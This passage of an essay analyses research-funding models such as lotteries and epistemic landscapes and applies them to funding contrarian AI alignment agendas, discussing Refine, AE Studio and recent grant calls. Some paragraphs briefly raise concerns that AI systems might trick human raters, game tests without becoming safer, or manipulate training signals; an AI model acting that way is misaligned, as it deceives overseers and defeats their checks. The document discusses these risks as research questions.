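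Harnagel compared ways of choosing projects on a landscape that changes over time. A pure lottery and a modified lottery did about as well as a funder that selected projects perfectly. She concluded that adding some randomness to grant decisions might be workable and was worth exploring in pilot studies.

Her result agrees with Avin's, which makes it less likely that his depended entirely on invented inputs. But the two models belong to the same family and may share mistakes. Also, a lottery could match a perfect selector and still fall well short of the best possible policy if crowding held the selector back, as it probably did in Avin's model.

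Neither model includes false results, which are one of the main reasons for screening proposals. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* describes a different kind of simulation, in which laboratories vary in rigour and new ones inherit the methods of those that publish most. False discoveries stayed rare when a modified lottery excluded laboratories whose false positive rate was above a set limit and then chose among the rest at random. But a real funder would have to estimate those rates and might wrongly exclude a careful laboratory with unfamiliar methods.

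### What publication data cannot measure

Publications record only the approaches that somebody has tried and written up. A landscape built from them has no heights for untried approaches, which are the ones a funder of unconventional research needs to know about. It also leaves out unpublished failures, which could make the explored ground look better than it is.

Even the explored approaches are hard to place on a map. *Challenges to the validity of topic reconstruction* tested whether common methods could recover known research topics in atomic, molecular and optical physics. The researchers combined two ways of linking papers through their citations with two algorithms for grouping them. None of the four combinations recovered the topics consistently. No single setting found all the narrow topics, and the methods found none of the medium-sized topics. A modeller who used such methods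 to decide which approaches are neighbours could get a misleading landscape.

Citation counts are a poor substitute for significance. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* reports a survey that asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 of the citations in their own papers. In 54% of cases, they said the cited work had little or no influence on them. Citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence, so the counts are somewhat informative. But showing researchers that a paper had few citations lowered their opinion of its quality. A landscape that used citation counts as heights would therefore probably underrate valuable work that most of a field ignores.

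A good match with data does not necessarily reveal the landscape's shape. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015) simulated how a discipline splits into groups with different views. The model had a single correct answer and no rugged landscape, yet it produced the same pattern of fragmentation that could be explained by groups settling on different local peaks. A field's split into schools therefore does not show that its landscape is rugged, although much of the advice about copying and diversity depends on whether it is.

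The pilot studies that Harnagel suggests would avoid some of these problems, because they do not require a map. A funder could divide similar applications at random between a lottery and an ordinary panel, then compare the research each group produced. The comparison would still require a way to judge significance that does not simply reward popularity, and it might take decades to see whether the lottery had opened up a line of work that the panel would have missed.

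## What the models imply for funding contrarian alignment agendas

Pilot studies like those Harnagel suggests might take decades to show results, but alignment funders have to decide now whether to support contrarian agendas. These are research programmes that rest on assumptions most funded researchers in the field reject or ignore. Several people have argued that the field needs more variety, but few of them rely on landscape models.

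### Who has argued for variety

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that alignment needed far more approaches than it had. Adam Shimi, who wrote it, led the alignment company's work on how alignment research makes progress. His subject was conceptual research, which asks what the problem is and what would count as solving it. He thought that no existing approach looked like a full solution, and that answers to hard scientific questions had often come from many lines of work that each supplied a piece of the evidence.

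Shimi, who cited no landscape model, blamed the lack of variety partly on training. Newcomers usually learn from an established researcher and absorb that person's assumptions before forming their own. Those who start alone get almost no feedback.

Conjecture tested the idea with Refine, a three-month programme that paid five participants to develop their own ideas. They spent two weeks discussing the philosophy of science and the alignment problem, then ten weeks writing up ideas and revising them after criticism. Shimi mentored all five himself, as a generalist who would not steer them towards his own agenda.

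The programme aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts.

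Shimi attributed the failure partly to recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. Refine's participants therefore came from a small part of the landscape, whereas the newcomers in Avin's model are scattered across it. The result should caution funders who expect an open invitation to produce unusual agendas, though Refine had only five participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that such programmes never work.

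AE Studio, a software consultancy that had worked on brain-computer interfaces, argued in 2023 for "neglected approaches" to alignment. If the dominant agendas might have reached only local maxima in the space of possible approaches, it reasoned, a varied set of neglected ones would probably explore more of that space. The argument uses landscape terms, though AE Studio cited no landscape model. Its ten suggestions included copying the mechanisms behind human empathy, using brain data to train AI systems, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

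In a footnote, AE Studio supported the argument with a calculation. If there are 100 neglected approaches and each has an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 approaches, the chance that at least one is crucial is over 99%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which AE Studio made for simplicity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 100 approaches fail for a shared reason, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance of being crucial. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is crucial drops to about 43%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of trying 100 approaches and the difficulty of recognising the right one.

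The philosopher Adrian Currie uses the landscape literature in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, citing Weisberg and Muldoon, Thoma, Pöyhönen, and Alexander and colleagues. He writes about research on threats to human survival in general, including those from AI, rather than alignment in particular.

Currie distinguishes cold searches, which work methodically through ideas close to what researchers already expect to succeed, from hot searches, which jump to distant ones. He argues that modern science rewards cold searches because scientists depend on their peers for money and approval, and applications have to promise definite results. The head of a large laboratory who gambles on a radical idea also risks the careers of junior staff. Even casual interest in a disreputable idea can damage a scientist's reputation. The philosopher Huw Price calls this a reputation trap.

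Currie argues that research on existential risk needs hotter, more exploratory searches because the events are unprecedented, the systems involved are interconnected, and nobody knows which questions will prove fruitful. Researchers don't know whether the landscape is rugged, or even what its dimensions are, so searching far away may be no riskier than searching nearby.

Currie points out that cautious researchers can search widely as a group if they start in scattered places, which is an argument for coordination more than for cognitive diversity. He uses the models to suggest what might help, but his argument rests mostly on his description of the field, and he leaves specific reforms to later research.

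### What the funders ask for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*) has invited unconventional work but set a high bar for it. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it announced about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, starred eight as favourites, and marked three others as having a high bar. It encouraged applicants to avoid those three if they could work in another area.

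One of those three was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new agendas for controlling systems far more capable than people. The funder wanted them because all the approaches now being discussed might be inadequate. The other two were conceptual work on the risks, and new kinds of language model that are easier to understand.

Open Philanthropy's call acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. This bias is a milder version of the limited view that makes peer review return to already explored areas in Avin's model. The comparison isn't exact, because Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its list and initially asked applicants for only 300 words. A high bar may also be reasonable where evaluators find it especially hard to tell good proposals from bad ones.

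The funder can also seek out neglected work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who would work with the funder's staff, lists pitching important neglected work to potential grantees as one of the trainees' possible tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with companies, charities and other public agencies. UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that the project aims for a greater "diversity of ideas and approaches", and in *Our priority research areas* it welcomes proposals on problems outside its list.

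In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applicants and gave grants to 60, fewer than 8% of those who applied. Total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The winners included LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives, information and memory could shape the behaviour of AI systems. A third project, at Stanford, aims to make training outcomes easier to predict. These projects bring new tools to alignment, but a project can come from another discipline without challenging the assumptions of most alignment researchers.

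The Alignment Project's assessors look for originality beyond "incremental improvements", as well as clearly defined objectives, expected outcomes and a team with a track record. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on milestones. These conditions protect the funders' money but are harder to meet for someone with an unfamiliar idea and no record in the field. Sulik and colleagues found that variety helped conformist communities only when scientists could persist through poor results. Grantees would have room to do so if a careful negative finding could meet a milestone, but not if milestones required steady improvement.

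UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Other funders offer grants of widely varying sizes. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes a Schmidt Sciences call for projects lasting one to three years, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to more than $5 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, but warns that a transition may delay the fund's grants. EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

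Small grants to individuals are probably the easiest way for a contrarian without an institution to get funding. Avin's triage rule reserves a share of the money for unfamiliar work, but neither Open Philanthropy's 2025 call nor the Alignment Project's guidance does.

### Can researchers see how valuable an approach is?

In the landscape models, a scientist who tries an approach learns its true value, and her colleagues agree on that value. Alignment researchers can rarely learn an approach's value so directly, because many of the systems they most want to make safe don't exist yet. A method may work on today's AI systems but fail on more capable ones. Open Philanthropy warns that many current techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers.

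To judge the work of Refine's participants, Conjecture lined up five established researchers to say whether they found it exciting. Their opinions are useful evidence, but they have research agendas of their own, and they would be estimating the work's expected value rather than measuring value already found.

This uncertainty weakens the evidence that popular agendas are the best ones, which favours spreading money more widely through small grants to several agendas. It also means that a contrarian could succeed without convincing anyone, and then the followers who supply much of the benefit in Thoma's model would never come. That favours funding agendas whose success would be visible to sceptics, for example because they predict a result that the mainstream does not expect.

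### Do negative results last?

False negatives can hide a good approach in any field, but alignment also has negative results that are correct when published and no longer hold a few years later. For instance, a method that requires a model to explain its reasoning in words might fail on a weak model and work on a stronger one.

Researchers also reject some agendas without trying them. AE Studio suspected this had happened to its proposal to learn from human empathy. It thought critics might be confusing the claim that neuroscience offers useful ideas with the much bolder claim that advanced AI will resemble a brain, but it did not survey them to check.

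This supports funding new tests of some rejected agendas, particularly those rejected on argument alone or after an experiment on a much weaker model. It gives little support for funding mavericks in Weisberg and Muldoon's sense, because they avoid approaches that others have already tried. A conventional researcher willing to repeat an unfashionable experiment would be more useful.

### Does the landscape change?

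New AI systems change which alignment methods are valuable. In Avin's simulations, lotteries did better than peer review on large, changing landscapes, because new areas of valuable research appeared where reviewers could not see them. If alignment works the same way, funders should keep some work going in areas that look unpromising today, so that somebody is already working nearby if those areas become valuable.

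Changes in the field can also destroy the value of a contrarian agenda. One reader of AE Studio's post proposed a new kind of language model designed with built-in social understanding. AE Studio replied that safety methods made specially for this design probably wouldn't transfer to the most dangerous systems if the design could not compete with the leading models. It preferred methods that assume little about a system's architecture.

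A changing landscape strengthens the case for contrarian work that would apply to many kinds of system. Work that would be useful only if the whole industry switched to an unusual design becomes harder to justify, unless the funder has some reason to expect the switch.

### What does a contrarian project cost?

Weisberg and Muldoon assumed that mavericks cost more than followers. In alignment, the cost of being a maverick varies greatly between projects. A theorist may need only a salary, and the smallest grants in the calls above would cover a short project. Someone who wants to test a new design for language models needs far more. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals of that kind to produce at least a model comparable to Pythia, a family of fairly small research models. It also set a higher bar for founding new organisations than for other grants.

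Besides needing money, a contrarian may have to learn the field without a mentor, build her own tools and put up with her colleagues' suspicion. AE Studio avoids some of these problems because, as 80,000 Hours' *AE Studio* explains, its commercial work pays for its alignment research. Few individual researchers have a profitable company to fund them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of about 15 full-time people work on AE Studio's agenda.

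These differences in cost favour contrarian theory and small experiments over contrarian engineering, at least until a cheap first test has gone well.

### Is there a deadline?

Most landscape simulations stop after a set number of rounds, with no penalty for the scientists when time runs out. Alignment researchers, however, may have to finish before AI systems become too capable to control. In 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It also noted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, though it thought there might still be enough time.

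The models differ on whether a short deadline favours exploration. In Wu's simulations, communities that copied the best colleague were ahead early on but fell behind later, so a short deadline favours the popular approach. In Thoma's simulations, when scientists could see only two or three patches away, a shorter deadline favoured more explorers, because somebody had to find the hills before anyone could work on them.

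Two advocates of variety have given up slow, indirect plans in response to shorter deadlines. AE Studio had intended to improve human intelligence through brain-computer interfaces so that people would be better at solving problems such as alignment. It switched to working on alignment directly because it now expected advanced AI sooner. After Refine, Shimi decided that training new researchers to find new directions leaves the hardest questions to the next generation, which makes more sense when there is plenty of time.

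A deadline counts against contrarian agendas that need decades, even if their assumptions are correct. It favors popular agendas only if they can finish in time. AE Studio reports that fewer than one in ten of the leading alignment researchers it surveyed believed current methods would solve the core problem before artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability). AE Studio promotes alternatives, so it has an interest in this result, but Open Philanthropy was also far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on systems well beyond human level.

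### Can an approach do harm?

The lowest value on an epistemic landscape is zero, so a failed exploration wastes only time. The reader who proposed the new kind of language model also objected that some alignment research could have negative value. For example, training AI systems on signals from the brain might produce a system that manipulates the signal instead of serving the person. They wanted funders to consider this downside along with an idea's potential, neglectedness and chance of success.

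AE Studio agreed that the dangers were serious but thought it would add little to them, because other companies were already advancing AI so fast. This argument is more convincing for a general increase in AI capabilities than for a new danger that the project itself creates. A funder who makes many small bets should therefore first screen out those that could do great damage. A pure lottery has no such screening, which is one of the stronger reasons for keeping expert reviewers.

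### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether other researchers follow. Its numbers are invented, not taken from a landscape model or alignment data.

Suppose that one more grant to a popular agenda yields 2 units of useful results. A contrarian grant of the same size has a 5% chance of opening a new line of research, and otherwise yields nothing. The new line is worth 60 units if other researchers join and 10 if nobody does. The expected yield is then

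- with followers: 0.05 × 60 = 3 units
- without followers: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units

The contrarian grant has a higher expected yield than the popular one if others would join a successful line of research, and a much lower one if they would not. If q is the chance that they would join, the contrarian grant's expected yield is 0.5 + 2.5q, which exceeds the popular grant's yield of 2 only if q is above 60%.

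The required chance changes quickly with the odds of success:

| Chance that the grant opens a new line | Chance of others joining needed to match the popular grant |
|---|---|
| 3% | Impossible, even if others are certain to join |
| 4% | 80% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% |

Nobody can estimate a new alignment agenda's chance of success precisely enough to tell 3% from 5%, yet that difference can reverse the funding decision. A funder may learn more by asking who would join the agenda and what result would persuade them to.

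So far the followers have been free, but they would have been doing something else. Suppose the new line needs n follow-up grants to become worth 60 units, and each of those grants would otherwise have yielded 2 units on the popular agenda. The funder pays for them only if the first grant succeeds, so the expected net yield is

0.05 × (60 − 2n) = 3 − 0.1n

With five follow-up grants, the result is 2.5 units, which still beats the popular grant, but with ten it falls to 2 units and no longer does. A funder can therefore improve the odds by setting aside money for follow-up work in advance, if a modest number of follow-up grants is enough.

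The funder must also be able to recognise success. If one in ten failed projects looks like a success and receives the same five follow-up grants, false successes occur 9.5% of the time and waste 10 units each, an expected loss of 0.95 units. This lowers the net yield from 2.5 to 1.55 units, below that of the popular grant. In this example, these errors are enough to reverse the funding decision, though they reduce the yield less than having no followers would.

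Finally, a funder who looks only at the average outcome can miss a large risk of getting nothing. If a funder makes 20 independent contrarian grants, each with a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. A funder who would abandon the programme after 20 failures should take that risk into account before starting.

The models don't provide a reliable value for q. In Alexander and colleagues' model, the repaired followers gained nothing from having mavericks nearby, while in Thoma's model, extractors that could see far enough gained a great deal from explorers. Everyone in both models recognises a success at once, but Currie's work on reputation traps suggests that researchers may hesitate to join a disreputable agenda even after a good result. 80,000 Hours lists Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research among AE Studio's partners, but working together on a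 project is weaker evidence than adopting an agenda.

### If AI makes first attempts cheaper

AI systems that do research could change these calculations by making ideas cheap to try. A commenter on AE Studio's post suggested that language-model agents would become the ultimate way to pursue neglected approaches, and cited Sakana AI's *AI Scientist* as an early demonstration.

If a funder could run ten contrarian trials for the price of one, each as likely to succeed as before, they would yield 10 × 0.5 = 5 units even if nobody followed, compared with 2 units from a popular grant. But AI may make popular research cheaper as well. If ten popular projects also cost the same as one, they yield 20 units, four times as much as the contrarian trials, which is the same ratio as before. Automation favours contrarian work only if it cuts the cost of a first attempt more than it cuts the cost of continuing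 established work.

Cheap trials also produce more results to check. At the rates in the calculation above, ten trials would produce an average of 0.5 real successes and 0.95 false ones, so nearly two out of three apparent successes would be false. If people have to examine each apparent success, their time becomes the main cost.

Checking the work of automated researchers may be especially difficult in alignment. Open Philanthropy lists among its concerns that AI systems might trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. An automated researcher could likewise learn to score well on a test without making any system safer. Automation is therefore most promising for contrarian ideas with a clear experimental test, and much less so for those that require rethinking what success means. AE Studio was also concerned that making AI better at research advances its general capabilities,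 so it thought helping human researchers might be safer.

### Objections and replies

An agenda's unpopularity is not evidence that it is good, because most possible ideas are unpopular, and most of those are unpopular for good reason. AE Studio's calculation does not account for this. It gives every neglected approach the same 1% chance of success, but a realistic list would include many with almost no chance.

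Advocates can accept the point and still argue for contrarian grants. If hundreds of people already study an approach, one more grant may add little, while the first serious test of a plausible alternative could add more. AE Studio asked for ideas that were both plausible and neglected. But somebody has to judge plausibility, and the most qualified judges usually belong to the mainstream. One way around this is to fund tests for which supporters and critics predict different results, since both would learn something whichever side was right.

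Some agendas are unpopular because researchers tested them and they failed. Funding them again would waste money, and the models give no reason to do so if the original result was correct. Whether to fund an unpopular agenda therefore depends on its history. Several failures in careful tests on current systems should count heavily against it, while a single failure on an obsolete system, or a dismissal based only on argument, should count for much less.

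Popular methods have also had disappointing results. Open Philanthropy said that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals, and it marked alternatives as a favourite topic. It also asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied technique for finding concepts inside neural networks. Funders can therefore respond to weak results by funding different methods within a mainstream topic, without backing a completely different view of the problem.

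The hardest objection to answer is that mentoring a contrarian takes an experienced researcher away from her own work. In a field with few senior researchers, that loss may be larger than the grant. Conjecture ended Refine partly for this reason. Shimi thought he was worse at building the field than almost everyone else he knew doing it, and that his own research on how to tackle alignment was more neglected.

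Generalist mentors were supposed to reduce the demand on experts' time, but Shimi was the only generalist at Refine. The Alignment Project spreads the work by assigning each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, though the sponsors are also experts with other work. Mentoring probably takes the least time when a grant brings in established researchers from another discipline, such as the economists studying incentives and memory, because they already know how to run a project and mainly need help understanding the alignment problem. A newcomer who must learn both how to do research and how to defend an unpopular agenda needs much more of a mentor's time.
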